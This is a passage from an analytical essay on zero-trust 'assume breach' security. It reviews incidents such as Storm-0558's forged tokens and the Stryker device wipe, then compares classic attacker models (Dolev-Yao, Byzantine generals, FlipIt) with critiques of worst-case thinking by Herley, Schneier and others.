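The best-known attacks on this core began with the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, in which spies corrupted a software update and also attacked sign-in systems. That December, NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) warned that attackers were abusing the trust between an organisation's own sign-in system and the cloud services that accept its tokens. The advisory text reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* describes intruders who broke into the sign-in system, stole the key that signs its tokens and forged their own, often to read email. It also warns that many other groups could use the method. Urgent Communications' *NSA, CISA warn of attacks on federated authentication* reports that the stolen keys let intruders get round two-factor authentication, and that CISA, which was investigating the campaign,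 referred organisations to the advisory.

Storm-0558 did something similar on a larger scale in May and June 2023, with a key belonging to Microsoft. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how tokens were checked meant that business email systems accepted it too. Together, the key and the flaw let the group open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service.

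The State Department's access rules did not stop the intruders, because the forged tokens identified them as the real owners of the mailboxes. The department detected them with an alert it had written itself, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which checked a log for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. This is an example of the seventh tenet, and it was possible only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the log. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge.

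Microsoft examined 46 theories of how the group got the key, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer, but still didn't know when the board published its report in 2024. The seven-year-old key was still valid because staff had changed the consumer keys by hand and stopped in 2021, after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. Rose and colleagues treat an outage of the core and an intruder in the core as separate threats, but here the effort to avoid another outage left an old key valid for an intruder to use.

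Google's researchers have linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that in that campaign, too, the intruders wanted to know how companies manage the keys behind their sign-in systems. A defence that makes every other route harder gives a group like this a reason to keep targeting the keys.

The largest recent case involved device management. On 11 March 2026 a cyberattack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. Alston & Bird, a law firm, cites public reports that Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, remotely wiped thousands of devices using Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing a company's laptops and phones. Neita, in *Stryker Incident Advisory*, suggests that the attackers had abused privileged access to Intune. The attack also disrupted orders, manufacturing and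 shipping. Rebolledo (2026), in *Agency Asks Companies to Secure Microsoft Tool After Stryker Cyberattack*, notes that Bloomberg reported delayed surgeries for some patients. Stryker said that no patient-related services or connected medical products were affected.

Stryker found no sign of malware, according to AHA's *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack* (2026). The attackers didn't need any if they could give the management tool a command that a real administrator could have given. Zero trust makes such tools more important because the policy engine needs reports on the health of every device. Software that can inspect and repair a laptop can usually erase it too.

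In its alert a week later, CISA (2026) urged companies to apply least privilege to administrators, with roles that limit which actions each one can take and on which devices. It also recommended that a second administrator approve high-impact actions such as wiping devices. Like a telephone call to confirm a change of bank details, this second check means that one stolen account is no longer enough to carry out the action. It adds little protection if the same person holds both roles.

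Accounts that belong to programs are harder to protect this way, because a program can't confirm anything by telephone. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft, that intruders took over such accounts in Microsoft's cloud and deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted. The intrusion lasted 18 hours. Attackers who want to destroy things can finish long before a typical investigation begins.

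Official guidance has begun to address keys and tokens specifically. NIST's draft warned that weak protection of tokens remained a serious risk to federal systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*. NIST (2026) announced the final version, written with CISA, on 15 September. It advises organisations to guard signing keys, limit what each key can do, give tokens a limited life and be able to cancel them, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*. A properly enforced limit on the key used in the 2023 intrusion would have kept the intruders out of business email, since that key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts. Short-lived tokens would not have stopped them, because anyone who holds a signing key can keep forging new ones.

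The guidance divides the work between cloud companies, which protect the keys and the sign-in service, and their customers, who set the access rules and review permissions. In 2023 both failures, the stolen key and the faulty check, were on Microsoft's side, so the State Department's email could have been stolen even if its access rules had been perfect.

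## Which worst-case assumptions have returned?

Computer scientists made worst-case assumptions about attackers decades before anyone used the term zero trust, but they seldom did so for all of an attacker's powers at once. These powers include network position, knowledge and the number of machines captured. A designer can assume the maximum or a realistic level for each, and the older texts differ mainly in which ones they maximise.

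### The attacker who controls the network

In the early 1970s the typical security problem was protecting one large computer that many people shared. The attacker might be another customer with a valid account, so locking the computer room did little good. By 1975 designers had the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. They also had least privilege and open design, which requires a system to stay secure even if attackers know how it works.

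Complete mediation is close to the third and sixth tenets of the NIST standard, which grant access for one session at a time and require checks before access. The NIST tenets apply to a whole company instead of one machine. The older rule was stricter about reusing earlier checks. Designers in 1975 were suspicious of any scheme that saved time by remembering the result of a check, because the user's permissions might have changed since. The third NIST tenet allows access based on a check made some time ago.

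Early designers leaned towards the worst case because security is a negative requirement. Showing that a system is secure means showing that no attack on it works, and testers trying to break into the general-purpose systems of the period kept succeeding. But designers also considered the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which is plenty against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second gets through them in under half a second. Proportionate defence is therefore about as old as complete mediation. Its weakness, then as now, was that nobody could reliably estimate how much effort most attacks would take, such as waiting for a programmer's mistake to turn up.

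Networks led designers further towards worst-case assumptions. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) described how two computers could prove their identities to each other by exchanging encrypted messages. They assumed that an intruder could place a computer on every communication path and copy, alter, replay or forge messages. They conceded that this might seem extreme, but thought no other view was safe for this kind of design.

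An example from *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) shows why. Suppose Ines sends Tomasz an account number, encrypted so that only he can read it, with both their names left unencrypted. Tomasz's computer confirms receipt by sending the number back, encrypted for whoever is named as the sender. An attacker on the network intercepts the message, replaces Ines's name with their own, and passes it on. Tomasz's computer follows the rules and sends back the account number encrypted for the attacker, who can read it without having broken any encryption.

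Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part fixes this. Dolev and Yao then show that adding another layer of encryption around the number, intended as an improvement, makes the exchange breakable again. The attacker records one reply, starts two ordinary conversations with Ines, and gets her computer to remove the layers of encryption.

Because such mistakes are hard to spot by eye, Dolev and Yao wrote down exactly what the attacker could do. Their attacker is a legitimate user who can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with anyone, and be contacted by anyone. Some attacks work only if Ines writes to Tomasz again, which she may never do, but Dolev and Yao count them anyway because they want a definition that covers the worst case. With this definition, they prove that a protocol in one simple family is secure exactly when two conditions hold, and they give an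 efficient procedure for deciding whether a protocol in a larger family is secure. A designer who assumed likely attackers instead would have had to estimate how often each trick occurs, and could not have proved such results.

In every other respect, the assumptions favor the defender. Dolev and Yao assume that the encryption is unbreakable and that the public directory of keys is safe from tampering. Needham and Schroeder assume that each participant has a secure environment to compute in, such as a personal computer.

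That last assumption caused trouble in their own design. In one version, a trusted server creates a new key for each conversation and seals a copy in a packet that only the payroll server can open. Ines's computer forwards the packet. The payroll server can't tell whether the packet is new or a recording, so it encrypts a random number with the key and expects a related number back. An eavesdropper who has only a recording can't reply correctly, but someone who has also stolen the old conversation key can, and can replay the packet whenever they like. *Authentication Revisited* acknowledged Denning and Sacco's criticism that such an enemy could impersonate Ines indefinitely, and discussed a remedy. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) described a different way for an intruder to impersonate someone in the other version, 17 years after that version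 was published. Both versions were flawed even though the design made a very strong assumption about the network.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, officially adopted this attacker as an assumption in 2003. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) told standards writers to assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, change or forge any packet undetected, but that the computers at each end have not been compromised. They wrote that defending against an attacker who controls one of those computers is "extraordinarily difficult", though a good design can limit the damage.

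Rescorla and Korver thought a sufficiently determined and well-funded attacker could defeat nearly any security system, so a designer's threat model has to state which attackers are out of scope. They also described weaker attackers, such as someone who can read traffic on the same office network but not change it. They noted that a firewall that blocks forged internal addresses gives no protection against an attacker already behind it.

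A company in 2003 could therefore encrypt its internet traffic against an attacker who controlled every cable and still trust every machine in its own building. The Jericho Forum in effect proposed applying the standards writers' view of the internet to the office network as well. Assume breach also drops the assumption that the computers at each end of a connection are uncompromised. An encrypted connection from Ines's laptop to the customer database keeps out eavesdroppers, but the attacker is on the laptop, so the encryption protects the attacker's traffic too.

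Standards writers later had doubts too. Arkko wrote in a 2019 draft that a threat model limited to communications was becoming outdated. Ekr and Chris (2020) proposed further considerations in *Considerations for modern COMSEC protocol design*, beginning with limits on how long a compromise stays useful to an attacker. Ekr is Rescorla's usual signature, so a co-author of the 2003 assumption was now helping to revise it.

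### Attackers inside, up to a number

Theorists had been studying hostile machines inside a system since around 1980, at first because of faulty hardware. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* how several computers can agree when some of them send different information to different partners. For example, a borderline signal from a radar unit might register as 0 on one processor and 1 on another. NASA and the US Army's missile defence command supported the work.

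In the paper's story, several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others an order to attack or retreat. All the loyal generals must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. Traitors may say anything to anyone.

If one of three generals is a traitor, they can't guarantee that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and act alike. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, and has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant has heard "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from the first lieutenant, and has to retreat by the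 same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander told them, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is lying, the other two still have two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

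In general, agreement among *n* computers survives *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. The proof reduces this to the case of three generals and one traitor, where agreement is impossible. If 3*f* generals could cope with *f* traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of *f* generals, since the one traitor would account for only *f* traitors in the larger group. Approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, requires just as many generals.

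The model assumes that traitors can be arbitrarily cunning and work together, and it limits only their number. If the wholesaler's 300 PCs had to agree on something this way, they could tolerate 99 traitors but not 100. The guarantee covers agreement but not secrecy, so a single traitor that can read the payroll can still leak it. The limit also means little when machines fail together. The technician's stolen password hash worked on every PC in the wholesaler's building, so an attacker who had it could turn all 300 into traitors in an afternoon.

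The 3*f* + 1 rule applies to messages whose contents the sender controls completely. If generals can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, they can reach agreement with any number of traitors, because the others can identify a commander who signs two different orders as a traitor. This much greater tolerance depends on trusting the signatures, and the theft of Microsoft's signing key shows what happens when that trust fails.

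In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) modeled an "infinitely-powerful" attacker who could move between machines, infecting every machine in the network at some point but only a fixed fraction of them at any one time. They made lateral movement a mathematical assumption some two decades before the enterprise doctrines appeared.

Their defence splits each secret among the machines and keeps changing the pieces. In a simplified version, the secret is 7, and three machines hold the values of the line 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two pieces determine the line and therefore the secret, but one piece reveals nothing. Every so often the machines jointly pick a random line that passes through zero, say 2*x*, and add its values to their pieces, which become 12, 17 and 22. The secret is still 7. An attacker who stole the 10 from the first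 machine last week and steals the 17 from the second machine today will draw a line through the two and get the wrong secret, 3.

This works only if the honest machines erase their old pieces, and Ostrovsky and Yung list several other conditions. Defenders must find infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones. Each infected machine must then restart from a clean copy in memory that the attacker can't alter. Some hardware must also be beyond the attacker's reach, or nobody could restart the machine. If machines are infected faster than they recover, the attacker eventually holds everything, which Ostrovsky and Yung call "a hopeless case".

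In 1991 they thought detection could realistically keep up, because network viruses were usually noticeable once they had been active for a while. That looks optimistic against a careful human intruder. Mandiant's red teams reach their objectives in about a week, while the median real intrusion goes undiscovered for two weeks.

Rivest (2011) compared most cryptography to the Maginot line in *Illegitimi non carborundum*, a lecture to cryptographers. Designers pick a line that the attacker supposedly can't cross, usually the theft of keys, and then wait behind it. Rivest objected that research that lets the attacker steal some of the key, but never all of it at once, only moves the line. He wanted models in which the attacker takes everything and the defender doesn't notice.

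The result was FlipIt, a game that Rivest developed with three colleagues at RSA Labs. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one thing, such as a password or a computer. Either can seize it at any moment, and neither sees the other's moves until making one of their own. Holding it earns one point per unit of time. The game assumes the worst case for the defender, since no defence keeps the attacker out, but it limits both players by deducting points for every move.

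If each side earns one point per day of control, the defender loses one point per reset, and the attacker loses one and a half per break-in, then the equilibrium between players who move at regular intervals without knowing each other's timing is a reset every 3 days and a break-in every 4.5. The attacker has control a third of the time but makes no net gain. If the attacker broke in more often than every two days, resetting would lose the defender more points than it gained. Regular timing is also vulnerable to an attacker who can learn the schedule. Rivest's example is a password changed every 90 days, where the attacker can break in just after each change.

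### Three attackers compared

Each of these models sets some of the attacker's powers to the maximum and limits at least one. The table separates the powers so that zero trust can be compared with these models. Rescorla and Korver describe an attacker by information, computing capability and control of the system. The table splits control into position, the number of captured components and power over the enforcement mechanism (the policy engine, the gateways and the sign-in system), because these can vary separately. The omnipotent attacker has every power at its maximum. The realistic attacker is the kind of criminal the furniture wholesaler should expect.

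| | Omnipotent attacker | Realistic attacker | Attacker assumed in zero trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside everything, always | Outside on most days, occasionally inside | Always inside |
| Knowledge of the system | Complete, including all keys | Public facts, plus whatever a search of the network turns up | May know the design and watch internal traffic, but doesn't have the signing keys |
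| Components held | All | One at first, more with time | Any one device or account, but not most of them |
| Skill and resources | Unlimited | Limited; often uses bought access and known techniques | Limited, at a level nobody states exactly |
| Power over enforcement | Can change any rule or approve any request | Usually none, unless an administrator's account falls | None in normal operation; a risk to guard against |

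Position is the only row where zero trust nearly matches the omnipotent attacker model. Rose and colleagues assume an attacker is present in the environment without asking how likely that is, just as Needham and Schroeder assumed one on every cable. The zero trust assumption covers the whole environment but doesn't put the attacker in every part of it at once.

The worst-case assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and the number of hostile components have only partly returned. Designers who follow the NIST tenets treat no device as safe, so any particular laptop may be hostile. But the system also learns normal behaviour from the devices and accounts it monitors, which works only if most of them are uncompromised. If an intruder has been copying 75 extra customer records a day since before monitoring began, that copying is part of the baseline. The zero trust literature gives no number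 like Lamport's one third for how many hostile devices the method can tolerate.

Rose and colleagues make modest assumptions about attackers' skill and aim for proportionate defence. They wrote mainly for civilian, unclassified systems, and say that zero trust, combined with other good practice, can protect against "common threats" through a managed approach to risk. They also list how attackers will respond to zero trust among the gaps in current knowledge. The Pentagon applies the same design against foreign intelligence services, so it has to withstand more skilled attackers, but it still assumes a limit to their skill. The design needs some limit, because putting a separate gateway in front of every database helps only if each gateway takes the attacker time or effort to get through.

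The last row matters most. Rose and colleagues exempt the policy engine from the assumption of a breach. If they didn't, the rest of the architecture would no longer make sense, because a gateway that enforces a compromised policy engine's decisions would let the attacker in. The older models also exempt something from attack. Dolev and Yao protect the directory of keys, and Ostrovsky and Yung keep some hardware out of the attacker's reach.

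The return to worst-case assumptions is partial. Designers now assume the worst about where the attacker is, but they still assume limits on the attacker's skill and on their power over the enforcement mechanism. Debora Plunkett went further in 2010 when she said the NSA had to assume that none of its components were safe, which, taken literally, includes the policy engine.

In theory, the wholesaler could relax the bound on the policy engine by running several engines and having each gateway follow the majority. With three engines, two could outvote a compromised one, provided that the gateway is uncompromised and the two sound engines start from the same information. If the engines exchange unsigned messages, agreeing on that information is the generals' problem again and takes four engines. The four would also need separate administrators and preferably different software, because voting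 gives no protection if one stolen password opens all of them.

A furniture wholesaler is unlikely to pay for that. After the attack on Stryker, CISA recommended requiring a second administrator to approve drastic actions, which applies the same idea at much lower cost. An attacker then has to take over two administrators' accounts instead of one. Designers in 1975 called this separation of privilege and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open.

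## Does assuming a breach contradict proportionate defence?

Assuming that an attacker is already inside takes money and work only when a company acts on it. Someone at the furniture wholesaler has to write the access rules, pay for the gateways and answer the phone when Tomasz can't open the payroll database from a hotel. Critics of worst-case thinking have long complained that people who give security advice ignore these burdens. Most of their arguments were first made about ordinary computer users, so the arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a company network.

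### The case for proportion

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people who choose weak passwords, reuse them and click through warnings are sensible to ignore security advice, because following it takes more effort than it is worth to them. The usual explanations had been that users were lazy or poorly taught.

Every user has to spend effort following security advice, often every day, while an attack harms only a few of them. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works every time.

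Herley did the same calculation for phishing. By one estimate, 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user. The standard advice was to check web addresses carefully for signs of forgery. If that takes a minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long as the time it could save. Herley put American phishing losses at only $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks usually refunded what their customers lost.

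Herley thought advisers overlook this because they describe what happens to a victim. If a fraction *p* of users falls victim each year, a victim's loss is 1/*p* times the average loss per user, or 270 times for phishing. Anyone who plans around the victim's loss will approve nearly any advice, since nearly any advice helps a little. Herley proposed a stricter test, that the cost of the advice to everyone must be less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm.

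Herley conceded that worst-case analysis is necessary for examining systems and protocols, and objected mainly to using it on users. Zero trust applies it to both. Once the wholesaler has blocked connections between its PCs, the rule takes no time from anyone whose work doesn't need those connections. Repeated sign-in prompts take time from 300 people, and Herley counted that kind of lost time.

Schneier (2009) quoted Herley's abstract in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* and commented that it "sounds like me". Six months later, in *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier (2010) criticised imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. Schneier thought this led people to count the dangers of one choice and ignore everything else, and to demand proof that a disaster is impossible before allowing anything. It also rewards ignorance, because the less people know,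 the more they can imagine.

Schneier's other objection was that worst cases can justify opposite decisions. That spring, volcanic ash from Iceland had closed much of Europe's airspace. Planes that flew might crash, but if they stayed on the ground, organs for transplant might arrive too late. Assuming a breach can also justify opposite decisions. If an attacker may be on any laptop, the wholesaler needs management software that can inspect and erase every laptop. If an attacker may control the management software, as reportedly happened at Stryker, the wholesaler is safer without it. To choose, it has to compare how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do.

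James Mickens, also at Microsoft, made a similar complaint humorously in *This World of Ours* (2014). He divided adversaries into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough against everyone else, he argued, but nothing will stop the Mossad, and his list of solutions for it begins with "Magical amulets?" Mickens wanted researchers to spend less time on exotic attackers and more on helping people choose good passwords. Applied to the wholesaler, the joke implies that internal defences are either unnecessary, because careful staff keep thieves out, or useless, because spies will always get past them.

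Herley and Pieters (2015) also criticise the argument that gives their paper on counterfactuals in security its title, *If you were attacked, you'd be sorry*. The statement may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to buy anything because it leaves out the chance of an attack. Herley's lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* applies the same logic to password reuse. Attackers exploit reuse, people suffer from it, and avoiding it would remove the risk. It doesn't follow that people should never reuse a password, because the effort of following the rule may outweigh the harm it prevents. Someone with a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of about 1,360 digits of pi.

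Assume breach is an argument of the same form. If an attacker were on Ines's laptop, the wholesaler would be sorry.

Herley's most general argument, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), is that no evidence can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, since an attack may still come later. To refute the claim, a critic would have to identify a secure system that lacks the measure, which nobody can do.

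Defences therefore accumulate, because every new attack is a reason to add a measure, while no observation is a reason to remove one. Nobody can rank the measures by evidence either. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to users mattered most. In the lecture, he also quotes the computer scientist Eugene Spafford's best guess that the old rule about changing passwords regularly came from a rough calculation by American defence contractors, who found that their mainframe would need several months to try every possible password. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley complained that the field had needed decades to find out how much of its password advice was wrong.

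Organisations do sometimes drop security measures. The White House budget office dropped its software attestation rules because it considered them burdensome and unproven, but it had not observed that agencies were secure without them.

Defining security to include the measure doesn't help either. If a company defines a secure password as one with at least eight characters, its rule becomes true by definition but no longer predicts who will be robbed. Herley says he used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble.

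### Rare ruin and attackers who adapt

Herley's calculations about users depend on losses being small, refundable and spread over millions of people. Company losses are often different. For example, a bank won't refund a stolen customer list. Ati, a reader of Schneier's 2009 post, also pointed out that a small business might collapse after a breach that looks mild on average.

Suppose the wholesaler runs a 1% risk each year of an attack that would bankrupt it. Over 30 years, that is a 26% chance of bankruptcy. An economist who adds up losses over thousands of firms can treat the 1% as a running cost. The owner of a single firm can't, because a bankrupt firm has no later years in which to recover the loss. The owner can reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

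The 1% is hard to estimate, though. Kangaroo, a commenter on Schneier's 2010 essay, argued that nearly unique events have no known odds, and that inventing a probability is worse than admitting ignorance. Kangaroo's example was the elegant formulas that banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the financial crisis. Herley's answer was that people who refuse to estimate probabilities still have to choose between measures, and they end up choosing by which assumptions seem plausible, which is just as subjective and harder to check.

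The risk of ruin doesn't justify unlimited spending either. Another commenter, HJohn, considered a comet that would destroy North America. If that loss is treated as practically infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero seems to justify any expense. The calculation makes sense only if it also includes whether the defence would work and what it would cost. A firm that fears bankruptcy should therefore still prefer a cheap measure that works to an expensive one that might not.

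Unlike natural hazards such as comets, attackers also react to defences. A reader signing as RH raised this objection to Herley's phishing calculation. If everyone stopped checking web addresses, phishing would pay better and become more common, so present losses understate the value of the advice to check them. The objection is weaker than it appears, because Herley reported that most users already ignored advice on passwords, apparently without harm. If people also ignore the advice on web addresses, present losses already largely reflect what happens without it.

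The objection is stronger for company networks, where administrators install the defences and staff can't easily ignore them. A wholesaler that removed its gateways because nobody had attacked them lately might soon be attacked, since the gateways may have been deterring attackers. But attackers need time and money to adapt. Herley argued that attackers who know everything and can switch methods without spending either are hard to model, while ordinary probabilities can describe attackers with realistic limits.

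Mickens's division of the world into the Mossad and everyone else leaves out most of the attackers in the cases so far. The thieves at the wholesaler had no special powers and needed only one of 300 people to open an attachment. Most of the damage came after they got in. Skilled state attackers can be caught too, as Storm-0558 was by the State Department's home-made alert. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, also warns readers who don't expect to face spies that spies' tools quite often end up in other hands.

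### Three charges, three readings

The critics object that assume breach starts from a worst case, that no evidence could refute it, and that it applies equally to every organisation, from a wholesaler to a defence ministry.

Herley's work makes the objection about evidence harder to answer. A successful attack will sooner or later correct designers who underestimate what an attacker can do, but no observation will reveal that they have overestimated it. Assume breach credits the attacker with a foothold, so if that assumption is wrong, no observation will reveal the mistake.

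However, people mean different things by the doctrine, and the charges against it are stronger for some meanings than for others. Some use it as a forecast that a breach will happen, others as a planning question about what an attacker with a foothold could take, and others as an absolute rule for handling every request.

| Reading | Is the premise a worst case? | Is it beyond refutation? | Does it bind everyone alike? |
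|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: you will be breached | Only if it means "you are breached today" | Yes, unless it has a date | Yes, although the odds differ |
| Planning question: given a foothold, what is lost? | No, unless the planner also budgets as if the foothold were certain | No, because testers can check the answers | Everyone can ask it, but the answers differ |
| Absolute rule: all traffic is a threat until verified | Yes | Yes | Yes, as worded |

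"You will be breached" is an ordinary estimate for the wholesaler, because under its invented odds it has an 86% chance of a breach within ten years. The NSA's stronger version, "You have probably been breached already", is a worst-case assumption for the wholesaler on nearly any given day, though it may be a fair guess for a ministry.

Herley points out that a forecast with no date can come true but can never turn out false. Fifteen quiet years at a firm therefore don't disprove the forecast that it will be breached. The claim that it has already been breached is even harder to disprove. If investigators search the network and find nothing, the intruder may be good at hiding, as Debora Plunkett said the best ones were. A believer can then take both an alarm and the lack of one as support.

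Calling a breach "inevitable" also ignores differences between firms. A warehouse with forty staff and a bank with forty thousand get the same forecast, though their odds of a breach in any one year may differ enormously. Neither firm can decide what to buy from the forecast alone, because an inevitable breach justifies backups and insurance as much as a gateway in front of every database.

When planning, defenders can suppose a breach without predicting one, just as a family can practise a fire drill without expecting a fire. A commenter on Schneier's essay, matt a, gave the example of a homeowner whose worst case is that the house burns down. That is a good reason to buy insurance and make sure the family knows the way out, but a bad reason to ban matches, candles and furnaces within fifty feet.

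The assumption that an intruder is already inside is false on most days, but that isn't a fault in itself. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot argue that scientists should judge a model by how accurate its predictions are, even if its assumptions look odd. Newton's theory, for example, works well when astronomers treat the sun as a single point. They also warn that an assumption may suit one purpose and not another. Ignoring air resistance is fine for calculating how a brick falls, but not a feather. Likewise, assuming a constant intruder can be a good way to design access rules and a very bad way to set a budget. The criticism of worst-case thinking is therefore fair when a planner budgets as if a foothold were certain, but not when the planner only asks what an intruder could do once inside.

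A test can show that the answers are wrong. The wholesaler can give a tester Ines's laptop and account and ask for the payroll file within ten days. If the tester gets it, the claim that the access rules confine an intruder who has a foothold is false. Herley accepts claims of this type because anyone who says a set of defences is sufficient risks being embarrassed by a successful attack.

Such tests also help with a problem that Herley raises about measuring whether a defence improves anything. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so similar outcomes don't prove that lifeboats are useless. A red team lets the wholesaler simulate an attack and see what happens, then repeat the exercise without one gateway. If testers do no better without the gateway, the wholesaler has some evidence for removing it, which the ratchet lacked.

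A red team shows what an attacker could do, but real criminals may never try it. One tester's failure may only mean that the tester performed poorly that time. The wholesaler would need several exercises with different testers before it removed anything.

Everyone can ask the planning question, but they don't all have to respond in the same way. A bakery with two staff and one laptop can answer it in a minute, because whoever controls the laptop has everything. The bakery has no internal network to divide, so it should keep a backup somewhere else and carry on with its business. At the wholesaler, the same question points to payroll and the technician's account that opens every PC.

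Assume breach can be read as a consequence of economic thinking about security. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must be perfect, because it suggests that every system with a flaw is worthless, and every large system has one. Gaynor would rather ask how much an attack costs and how much the target is worth to the attacker. Running programs in isolated compartments and watching for intruders both assume that some attacks succeed, but they can still make an attack unprofitable. On a well-monitored network, the intruder, rather than the defender, has to avoid every mistake.

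Gaynor also gives a reason to lean towards pessimism. A firm that plans for amateurs and then faces the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, will be wrong however carefully it calculated. Overestimating the attacker wastes money, but underestimating them can destroy the company. How far to lean again depends on the price of the precautions. Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's commenters, points out that unlikely events often belong to a class with more likely ones, and that a single precaution may cover the whole class. The rule that keeps a hijacked sales account out of payroll also stops a bored salesperson and a good deal of malware, so the wholesaler doesn't have to justify it by the threat of the most skilled intruders alone.

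**The absolute rule.** Kindervag told security staff to assume that "all traffic is threat traffic until it is verified", and required that it be authorised, inspected and secured. The rule does not consider how likely an attack is, how valuable the data are or what checking costs. Ten years later, a post on Forrester's *Zero Trust* blog described the idea as the belief that trust is itself a vulnerability. All three charges hold against this reading, because it assumes the maximum chance of hostility for every packet and exempts nobody.

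No outcome would count as evidence against the rule, either. If a firm ignores it and stays safe, supporters can say the attack hasn't come yet. If a firm follows it and suffers a breach, they can say the firm's policy was wrong, as Kindervag said of such failures in 2026.

Still, a flat rule can be proportionate if following it takes less effort than deciding each case. Herley distinguishes measures that take effort once from measures that take effort for ever. Engineers who spend a month on an unneeded proof about a piece of software waste that month, whereas a needless password rule wastes time every day. Encrypting all traffic inside the wholesaler's network is mostly a one-time job, and leaving it on everywhere probably takes less effort than deciding which cables need it. Making Tomasz prove his identity again every twenty minutes keeps taking up his time, and the wholesaler should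 ask what it gets in return.

Kindervag expected this difficulty and wrote that automation could do much of the checking and keep it from becoming a burden. Where it does, the rule's strictness does little harm. But some items on the list still need people. Someone has to investigate the alerts, for example, even if a computer logs all the traffic.

### What the NIST standard asks for

Rose and colleagues sometimes write in absolute terms, as when they say devices should "always act as if an attacker is present". But they use the language of proportionate defence when they discuss how much an organisation should do in response. Access rules depend on the needs of the business and an "acceptable level of risk". Checks during a session should strike a "balance of security, availability, usability, and cost-efficiency". They describe the whole effort as a "managed risk approach".

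Rose and colleagues also give an example of too much security, in which an organisation cuts a database off from the network and lets people reach it only from a terminal wired directly to it. An attacker on Ines's laptop would then have almost no way to reach the data. They call this "disproportionately restrictive" in most cases, because it could keep staff from doing their work. Someone who based spending on the worst case alone would have trouble explaining why the terminal is usually excessive.

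The standard therefore mostly fits the planning question. Under it, designers assume that an attacker is already inside the network, then use a separate risk assessment to decide how much to do about it. This answers the charge of contradiction, but not completely, because Rose and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what level of risk is acceptable and refer federal agencies to NIST's general risk management framework for the method. An agency that finds every risk unacceptable can follow their text as faithfully as one that accepts most risks. The text allows for proportionate defence but does not show how much internal defence would be proportionate.

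Private organisations can choose whether to use the standard, and NIST describes the practices in its companion guide as voluntary too. The criticism that zero trust imposes uniform requirements applies much better to the governments that made it mandatory. The Pentagon requires 91 activities across a department that runs both nuclear forces and grocery shops. Civilian agencies have more flexibility, since auditors examine their most valuable systems most closely.

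### A version that could turn out false

In the IEEE interview, Herley advised managers to describe the evidence that would change their minds about a policy, and to suspect any policy for which they can't. Herley also proposed a fixed form for claims that a measure improves security, in which the claimant states the conditions where people with the measure should fare visibly better than people without it. If those conditions occur and both groups fare the same, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite, so "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" won't do, because the claimant can always reply that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

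Assume breach fits this form surprisingly well, because it already names the condition, which is a foothold. A refutable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

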